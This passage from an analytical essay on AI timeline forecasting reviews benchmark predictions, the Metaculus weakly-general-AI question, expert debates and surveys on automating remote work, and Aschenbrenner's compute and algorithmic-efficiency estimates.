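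The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and people's views about existential risk. A good forecast of the 2024 MATH score is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about AI in 2050. Superforecasters and experts also disagree about the nearer future. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%.

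### Why the forecasts were too slow

A score near zero is weak evidence of how fast a system will improve. In 2021 only a few models had attempted MATH, and they failed at most kinds of problem. A model that cannot reliably do arithmetic or basic algebra will fail almost everything, but once it can, it becomes able to solve many problems at about the same time. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had already risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. Someone who had looked at several benchmarks like this would probably have given a much wider distribution for MATH.

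Publishing a benchmark also encourages researchers to work on it. Minerva combined a large model, more mathematical text, written reasoning and repeated attempts, and extending the 2021 trend could not show the effect of combining them. People inside AI companies sometimes know results before they are public. One forecaster who entered both contests learned GPT-4's score months before the public did, and then declined to answer the MMLU questions.

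Superforecasters may have been at a particular disadvantage because they usually forecast geopolitics, where assuming that little will change often works well. Sempere (2023) argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been fairly accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on a benchmark of AI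 research tasks, but 20 points too low on a hacking benchmark. These forecasters had far more results to extrapolate from than those of 2021, and they were looking only a year ahead.

### Metaculus and "weakly general" AI

A benchmark score settles a forecast cleanly but covers one kind of task. The Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI, open since January 2020, tries to get round this by combining four tests:

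- a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a competition in which judges try to tell chatbots from people
- at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- a mark at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
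- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the normal controls.

A single system has to do all of this. It must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. Metaculus accepts either a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developer, and if people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

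The 75th percentile on the SAT was 600 points out of 800 in 2016, a score that many ordinary students reach. By February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick thought that only the Atari game was left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. A single later model could presumably pass all three.

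The Metaculus community's median forecast has nevertheless moved later. In February 2025, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2026, with a quarter of the probability after 2029. The median moved to February 2027 by June and October 2027 by autumn, over the same period in which AI won Olympiad gold. The question was still open in July 2026, and the median had barely changed.

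*Montezuma's Revenge* is an awkward test for a language model. The player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so trial and error gives little guidance at first. The 100-hour limit also rules out systems that learn by playing for the equivalent of years. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 showed broad ability with language and DeepMind's Agent57 with Atari games. But the question requires one system with both abilities, which makes sense because a person who can pass an exam can also learn a game.

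Other criteria are hard to check. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data to show that it contains fewer than ten SAT exams. A judge in a Turing test could expose many chatbots by asking for something that their developers have told them to refuse. The game itself may no longer be the main obstacle. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a set of scored predictions by Cotra, reports that AI systems had finished several long video games by August 2026. Someone would still have to run the exact test, within the time limit, on a system that also meets the other three criteria. There is little commercial reason to do this, and the forecast date depends partly on whether anyone does.

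### What high-school-level performance means

A person's exam mark is a useful guide to abilities that the exam does not test. A student who does well in mathematics can usually also remember last week's instructions, notice when a project is going wrong and get better at a summer job. GPT-4 did well in exams too, but an employer could not have relied on it to complete a week-long project meant for a student.

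One reason is that exams suit language models unusually well. An exam question contains nearly all the information needed to answer it, the answer is short, and developers can train a model on huge numbers of similar problems with known solutions. A project at work, by contrast, might depend on a conversation from last month or a customer who keeps changing the request, and it may take weeks to find out whether a decision was good. Errors also accumulate over a long task, as in the earlier 100-step example.

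Learning on the job is a separate problem because a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. After that, the model can use a correction only if it is in the current input or in notes the model can consult. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Vox quoted in September 2025, argued that human workers keep making small improvements as they work, and saw no easy way to add this ability to existing models.

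There has been progress since then. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning. Much of the apparent inability to learn may therefore depend on how the surrounding software handles memory. But these environments are small and self-contained, and doing well in them falls short of getting better at a job over a year.

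A sceptic would conclude that high-school exams are a poor milestone, because scores that correlate with general competence in people are not a reliable guide to it in AI. Adding more academic tests may not help, since AI can keep improving at mathematics without becoming good at a job. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, thinks it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s AI will be vastly better than people at mathematics and other formal subjects but worse than them at most white-collar jobs.

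The case for treating the exams as a real stage of progress is that AI kept improving at harder mathematics. The systems that won Olympiad gold in 2025 missed the sixth problem, but a year later AI got full marks. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August she thought this prediction had probably failed, although the evidence was more ambiguous than she had first assumed. If MATH had measured only skill at school problems, improvement on it would probably not have led to research mathematics. The link between general scores and task length in the Rosetta Stone analysis also supports this case.

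Both views can be right because they concern different uses of the milestone. The exams were good evidence that models were becoming more capable, and forecasters who dismissed MATH as out of reach missed important progress. But the exams were poor evidence about when a model could replace a person with the same marks. This matters for any forecast that describes models by school level, such as the 2024 forecast that compared GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. The comparison fits how well GPT-4 answered questions, but it is a much weaker guide to what the model could do with a week and a list of tasks.

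## Asking experts when remote jobs could be automated

Exam results are a poor guide to when AI could do a job, so some forecasters have asked about jobs directly. In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, invited three of them to debate the question in writing for three hours. Each estimated how long it would be before AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

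AI only had to be capable of doing the jobs, so the forecasts did not need to allow for slow adoption by employers. Because all three experts answered the same question, the tenfold spread in their answers mostly reflects different beliefs about AI.

### The arguments for 4, 13 and 40 years

Kokotajlo and Cotra started from Cotra's model of compute requirements and added Davidson's feedback effect from AI research. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, partly because he expected training on short tasks to carry over to long ones. He guessed that a developer could train a model on 100 trillion short predictions and then on at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If a short prediction takes one subjective second, adding the long tasks would only double the total computation, while making all 100 trillion examples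 that long would multiply it by a million.

He also expected AI to speed up AI research before it could do most other jobs. GPT-4 already wrote good code, and he thought his team at OpenAI could work about ten times as fast with an AI engineer as capable as a human working remotely. Faster research would not produce more chips, but he believed enough improvements in algorithms remained undiscovered for progress to continue without them.

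Cotra agreed with the outline but expected more obstacles. She said models were still bad at learning something new from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. Computer vision had seemed nearly good enough for self-driving cars five to ten years earlier, but handling rare situations had taken years more work. Kokotajlo doubted that getting from GPT-4 to an AI that could work as a remote engineer would take ten years and 10,000 times more training compute. Cotra thought that estimate was about right, because she had repeatedly overestimated how quickly impressive abilities would become economically valuable. Kokotajlo replied that the delays showed how long it takes to build products, and that AI companies would use such an engineer themselves long before the wider economy did.

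They also disagreed about whether AI would reach the milestone before chip production limited progress. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that it would arrive within three or four years, while developers could still scale up quickly by spending more. After that, developers would need new data centres and chip factories, so progress would slow. Kokotajlo thought AI was more likely than not to reach the milestone before that slowdown.

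Erdil was less sure that the compute-based approach was right. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. If he had been certain of this, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. If it had not, he saw no clear path to human-level AI and assumed the long waits typical of technologies nobody yet knows how to build. He gave a one-in-three chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. He admitted that his median of 40 years was mostly intuition.

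Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed partly over how to adjust for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for this. Erdil would multiply the expected wait, while Kokotajlo would add about three years, because he thought the law applied to plans made of many imagined steps and not to measured trends. Nobody halves the slope of decades of steady improvement in computer chips to allow for delays. This reasoning is a good defence of projecting compute, but it works less well for jobs. There was no measured trend in the share of remote jobs AI could do, so Kokotajlo still had to imagine how engineers would get from a larger model to a competent employee.

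### What would have changed their minds

Cotra suggested a test of whether AI could learn as flexibly as people. Developers would train a system on many types of video game, such as platform games and visual novels, then give it a first-person shooter, a type it had never seen. Erdil said he would move substantially towards her view if, in 2025, a system played the shooter decently after about an hour. The same result would have moved Cotra towards Kokotajlo's dates. She did not expect such flexibility soon, but thought AI could automate AI research without it. She compared a system trained heavily on code to a grizzly bear with an instinct for catching salmon, and contrasted this with the human brain, which evolved on the savannah but can learn to run a company.

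Kokotajlo then wrote a six-stage scenario, and each of them gave a probability of AGI by 2027 at every stage:

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 that can use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Autumn 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some new games decently at once | 70% | 50% | 15% |
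| 4. Autumn 2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Autumn 2026: superintelligent AI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's probabilities rise fairly evenly, while most of Erdil's increase comes at stage 5. He took that stage to mean that AI could run almost the whole company. His probability would have stayed far below 95% if AI could automate only the research.

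In a later comment under the debate, published as *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world had reached roughly stage 4, a few months late. The last two stages did not arrive on schedule. By December 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, but not nearly all of it. (Kokotajlo had meant the scenario as a thought experiment, and his median was a year later.)

Several developments came sooner than Erdil himself had imagined. He thought AI might win Olympiad gold in five years, but it took less than two. He imagined individual AI companies earning around $30 billion a year after ten years. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026).

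The video-game evidence is less clear. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn unfamiliar environments quickly, but those environments are much simpler than a first-person shooter. Cotra had also pointed out that someone with Erdil's views should care how closely the training games resembled the test.

By early 2025, Cotra expected the milestone much sooner than she had before. Benchmarks of tasks lasting up to a few hours, which she had expected to saturate in two to three years, were on course to do so in one to one and a half. Her new forecast was slightly longer than the midpoint between her old median and Kokotajlo's, which is about seven years using the geometric mean. One piece of evidence had pointed to a later date. She had expected AI to book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it before it could do hour-long programming tasks, but the programming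 came first. This order fits her comparison with the grizzly bear quite well.

### The case for multi-decade timelines

Erdil also brought his forecast forward, though he remained much more sceptical. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

He began with revenue. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home, and he estimated the worldwide figure at $20 trillion. He reasoned that if AI did all this work, the AI industry's annual revenue should be about $20 trillion. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, would reach that level in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would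 take about 250 years.

Erdil thought the second projection was far too pessimistic and preferred one between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. Going from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes between seven and eight doublings. If the first takes a year and growth then slows in this way, the total is more than 30 years, compared with under eight at a constant rate. His 20-year median falls between those two figures. He cited internet companies as a precedent. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, doubled at most twice more in the following quarter-century.

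Erdil also considered the cost of running AI. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that require many steps. He expected computers' advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that human brains do well. Automating all remote work might then need about as much computation as the brains of the people doing it. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the world's brains together perform nearly 10²⁵. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹, some 2,000 times less. If prices keep falling at the current rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years.

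He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development enough to break these trends. Researchers do messy work that coding tests leave out, and experiments need chips and data as well as ideas. He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He admitted his arguments against this were not very strong.

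Revenue and total computing power are better guides to when AI will have taken over remote work than to when it could do any particular remote job. A few thousand copies of a capable agent would be enough to show that the jobs can be automated. Revenue could also stay well below the wages of the workers AI replaces if competition makes AI cheap. So Erdil's case is stronger as a forecast of economic change than as an answer to the 2023 question.

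### What AI researchers expected

For the survey behind the 2047 and 2116 dates, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and got replies from 15%, a normal rate for a survey of this size. They kept the topic vague in the invitation so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views about AI. A $50 reward brought in more replies in a trial, so they offered it to everyone. Their checks found no large bias from people declining to take part, but such checks cannot rule it out.

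Most questions went to only a randomly assigned part of the sample. The 2047 median for every task came from 1,714 respondents, and the 2116 median for every occupation came from 774. Both definitions include physical work, so a consistent forecaster should expect AI to be able to do all remote jobs earlier than either date.

The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so one unusual sample cannot explain it. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers estimated a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated within 122 years.

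The questions about specific jobs may explain some of it, because they ended by asking respondents to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later answer than someone thinking about tasks in general. Respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced especially fast.

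With averaging, a fairly small group of sceptics can also make the combined date decades later. If three in ten respondents see no chance of an event by a given year, the other seven must give it an average chance of 71% for the combined forecast to reach 50%.

In the journal version of the survey, Grace and colleagues also reported a less direct estimate. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate gave a median wait of 19 years, close to the 24-year estimate for all tasks and far from the 93-year estimate for all occupations. This is a reason to take the earlier date more seriously, though people may expect their own area to reach human level sooner than others.

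Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. In the previous six years, the date for tasks had moved by only one year and the date for occupations had become later. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. The 2023 survey covered four more venues, but researchers from the original two gave answers similar to those of the other researchers. The average date for 32 narrower tasks moved by only one year, but respondents expected most of these within a decade, so they had less room to revise.

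Some of the narrower forecasts have already proved much too slow. Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by djbinder on LessWrong (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Such large errors about intellectual work are a reason to doubt the late dates for remote jobs, but they are weaker evidence about physical jobs such as wiring a house, which respondents expected AI to be able to do in 17 years.

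### A panel with a closer definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer forecasts for a milestone much closer to remote work. They come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 the panel considered a commercially available AI system that could

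- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation
- do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation
- cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, but their median year was 2047.

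The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the probability that the panel agrees by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The panel might also take some time to agree that AI had met the definition. Still, the forecast is far later than Cotra's 2023 median, even though AI had advanced faster than she expected.

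An earlier question shows why the wording matters. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and first reported the answers as probabilities of each outcome. But someone certain that a quarter of the panel would call progress rapid would answer 25%, without believing that rapid progress had a 25% chance. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting this.

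The panel also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts had again expected near-term progress to be slower than it was, although we can't infer from this how far off their 2050 date is.

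### Dates from company leaders

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that such AI could do weeks of work on its own, like a capable employee, and that millions of copies could run at once.

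In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt turned Anthropic's prediction into a forecast that people could check. He took it to mean that AI could do virtually all AI research, all the remote scientific research at most companies, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the prediction as false. He gave it a probability of about 6%, and assumed Anthropic's was about 50% because the company had not stated one.

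Greenblatt worked backwards from March 2027 to work out what should happen before then. AI would need to complete most day-long engineering tasks at an AI company by March 2026, most two-week tasks by June and most tasks lasting many months by September. By December, it would need to have almost completely automated research engineering. On the existing trend, AI would be able to do much less by the end of 2026. On the easier tasks METR uses, it would succeed 50% of the time at tasks of about 16 hours, or 80% of the time at tasks of three hours.

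The Mythos preview passed the three-hour mark in May, well ahead of that trend. Even so, by late 2026 agents often finished software tasks of a day or more, which is closer to Greenblatt's requirement for March than to the one for September. Amodei also wrote that powerful AI would be able to prove unsolved theorems, and AI now does this. The hardest part to meet is probably the reliable, independent work that remote jobs require.

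Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI slightly later. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, or roughly 2028–2029, and is "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In January 2025 he had said three to five years, or 2028–2030, so his expected wait is shorter mainly because time has passed.

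Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. This is an easier milestone than Hassabis's or Anthropic's, and could arrive before AI can replace most specialists who work remotely.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

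Cotra gave limited weight to forecasts from people at AI companies, although they see unreleased models and know which research is working. In her experience they thought less rigorously about the conceptual arguments, and some had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. She found this unsurprising given their incentives and social surroundings. Another participant in the discussion doubted that most of them had much practical experience with agents, because their jobs were about other things.

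A company that needs billions of dollars from investors benefits if those investors believe AGI is close, though warnings about imminent and dangerous AI can also bring regulation. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to found or join an AI company, so forecasts from these companies would tend to be early even if nobody exaggerated.

But commercial interest cannot explain all the early dates. Around 2000, a decade before he helped found DeepMind, Legg was already predicting the late 2020s. Kokotajlo still had a median of 2027 in early 2025, after leaving OpenAI. Insiders' dates have also moved in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that Amodei, Kokotajlo and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later between 2025 and early 2026. Everyone in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 then moved earlier.

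Insiders have been least accurate about how quickly new abilities change everyday work. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025, and Greenblatt judged that this had not come true. Even where AI wrote much of the code, Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster. Outside experts have mostly underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests. It therefore makes sense to give insiders more weight on what the next models will be able to do than on when those models could replace whole jobs. Anthropic's forecast is the first of the insiders' that can be checked, in July 2027 under the deadline Greenblatt set, and Legg's can be checked at the end of that year.

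## Counting orders of magnitude: the 2024 forecast of a drop-in remote worker by 2027

Company leaders have mostly given dates without showing a calculation. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, published one that June in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He expected something like a drop-in remote worker, able to do essentially any job that people do remotely, by the end of 2027.

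OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner that April, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gave him a commercial interest in people believing him, although he worked almost entirely from public data that anyone can check. He gave no probability for 2027, and "strikingly plausible" could mean 30% or 70%, so readers can't treat the forecast as a median.

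### From preschooler to high-schooler

Aschenbrenner compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler because it could put together a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five. He compared GPT-3, from 2020, to an elementary-school pupil because it could do simple arithmetic, correct grammar and write short pieces of code. He compared GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler because it could write and debug long programs and did better than most high-schoolers on their exams. He called these comparisons highly imperfect, since GPT-4 was much better than a smart high-schooler at some tasks and could not do others at all.

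He argued that if AI went from preschool to high-school level in four years, we can measure what developers put in during those years and ask whether a similar amount is coming. If it is, we should expect another jump of the same size. He thought that such a jump, starting from the level of a smart high-schooler, would probably lead to a system better than people with PhDs.

He measured the inputs in orders of magnitude. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold.

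| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (total) | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company in 2027 could train an equally capable model in about a minute.

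The yearly rates fall slightly short of this total. Half an order of magnitude a year from each source adds up to four orders of magnitude in four years, which is less than even the low estimate for the previous jump. To reach five, compute has to grow by nearly three orders of magnitude, which Aschenbrenner called plausible, whereas he thought two were very likely. Another way to reach five is to count five years of growth, starting in 2022, when OpenAI finished the main part of GPT-4's training. Either choice is defensible, but his best guess is somewhat more optimistic than his yearly rates imply.

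Aschenbrenner put so much weight on this decade because he thought that someone unsure what AGI requires should spread their probability over orders of magnitude of effective compute, much as Cotra had done. He had previously thought they should spread it over many decades. He expected effective compute to grow by about ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s and by far fewer per decade afterwards, because spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over 20 orders of magnitude should then give a 50% chance of AGI to a decade that covers ten of them. By the same reasoning, if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, it could be a long way off.

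### Unhobbling

A bigger jump in effective compute would only produce a cleverer chatbot. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a remote worker also relied on "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has.

He gave several examples. After OpenAI trained a small model on human ratings of its answers, raters liked it as much as a model over 100 times larger without this training. On mathematics problems, letting models reason step by step could help as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14–23% with the scaffolding of an agent called Devin. On METR's agent tasks, tools, scaffolding and better training after the main phase raised the same underlying model's score from 5% to nearly 40%.

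Aschenbrenner did not add these gains to the sum because their size varies greatly between tasks, even though this is the step that matters most for remote jobs. He guessed that they were at least roughly as large as the gains from compute or from efficiency.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought models still lacked three things, including knowledge of the workplace and the ability to use a computer as a person does. He compared GPT-4 to a bright new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier and had not read any company documents or met the team. He hoped developers could fix this by giving models very long inputs. Models also needed to be able to use email, video calls and ordinary software.

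Finally, Aschenbrenner thought models needed to be able to think for longer. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 word fragments a minute. GPT-4 could use a few hundred before its reasoning became incoherent, equivalent to a few minutes of thought, while several months of work would take millions. He thought a small amount of extra training might teach models to plan and correct their mistakes over such lengths. In the board game Hex, researchers had found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, thinking 10,000 times longer would improve them as much as about three orders of magnitude more training compute.

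He expected the economic effects to come suddenly. Companies have to rebuild their procedures to get much out of a chatbot, but they could give a drop-in remote worker an account and a list of tasks. Better agents might therefore arrive before most companies had finished adapting to the earlier, weaker ones. He acknowledged that unhobbling might fall short, so that AI systems would remain expert chatbots and not become co-workers. He also saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall because developers were running out of internet text to train on.

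### How fast training compute has grown

Aschenbrenner's figure for compute was, if anything, a little low. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

The largest run in that estimate is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after using about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Aschenbrenner put GPT-4 at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, so Grok 4 used roughly 12 to 60 times as much, or 1.1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude more. Growth at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would have given an increase of about 1.2 between the two releases, and growth at 0.7 would have given 1.6. Both figures fall within the estimated range, so we can't use this comparison to tell which rate is right. To reach the two orders of magnitude that he thought very likely, someone would need to train a model with about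 four times Grok 4's compute by the end of 2027. Three orders of magnitude would take about 40 times as much.

The average since 2020 also includes a pause in growth. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025, and companies were reportedly already getting less than they had hoped from making the main training phase larger. Developers put more effort into teaching existing models to reason. Epoch AI later noted a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

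Spending on computing has continued to rise, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest companies cannot keep increasing their computing power faster than that indefinitely.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

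Efficiency is harder to measure, because nobody retrains old models with every new method. Aschenbrenner relied partly on Ho and colleagues, who inferred it from the published results of about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

They started with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better:

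loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the results. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow by a fixed percentage every year even when the real quantities stay the same. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to six years of better methods.

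Training compute is proportional to N × D, so adding the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data gives the rate at which better methods increase effective compute. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

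A halving every 8.4 months is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, or 0.43 orders of magnitude. The interval runs from 0.25 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, or 1 to 3.2 over four years. Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 3 was therefore a fair reflection of the best study available in 2024.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about extending the trend. It implied a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but no pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. Newer models also tended to be larger, which made it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

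Whitfill (2025) identified a related problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula assumes that everyone has equally good methods in a given year. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the benefit of their methods would be attributed to size, and progress would look too slow. If groups with small budgets had the best methods, progress would look too fast. In a simple simulation, the error could be as large as fourfold in either direction. The summary *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* also describes weak evidence that Ho and colleagues' estimate was nine times too high.

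Other methods give much higher figures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. It found that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. These figures measure progress in reaching levels that another model may already have reached, which a developer can often do with little compute by training a small model on a large model's answers. One early model trained this way kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Such copying does not help anyone build the first model at a new level, which Aschenbrenner's forecast requires. However, some studies that tried to exclude copied models also found very fast progress.

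Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, now guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. His guess includes gains from training models to reason, which Aschenbrenner would have counted as unhobbling, so adding unhobbling to the tenfold rate counts some progress twice.

### Whether efficiency can grow without more compute

A tenfold efficiency gain every year would make the methods behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. That looks odd, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

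Part of the explanation may be better training data, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by choosing one public model design and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

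Together, the two improvements raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate in the 2024 study. Patel and Han gave several reasons why their figure might be too low for frontier models. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, about two million times less than GPT-4, and some inventions help only in large models or with long inputs. They also left out text written by other models. But their figure might also be too high, because careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text.

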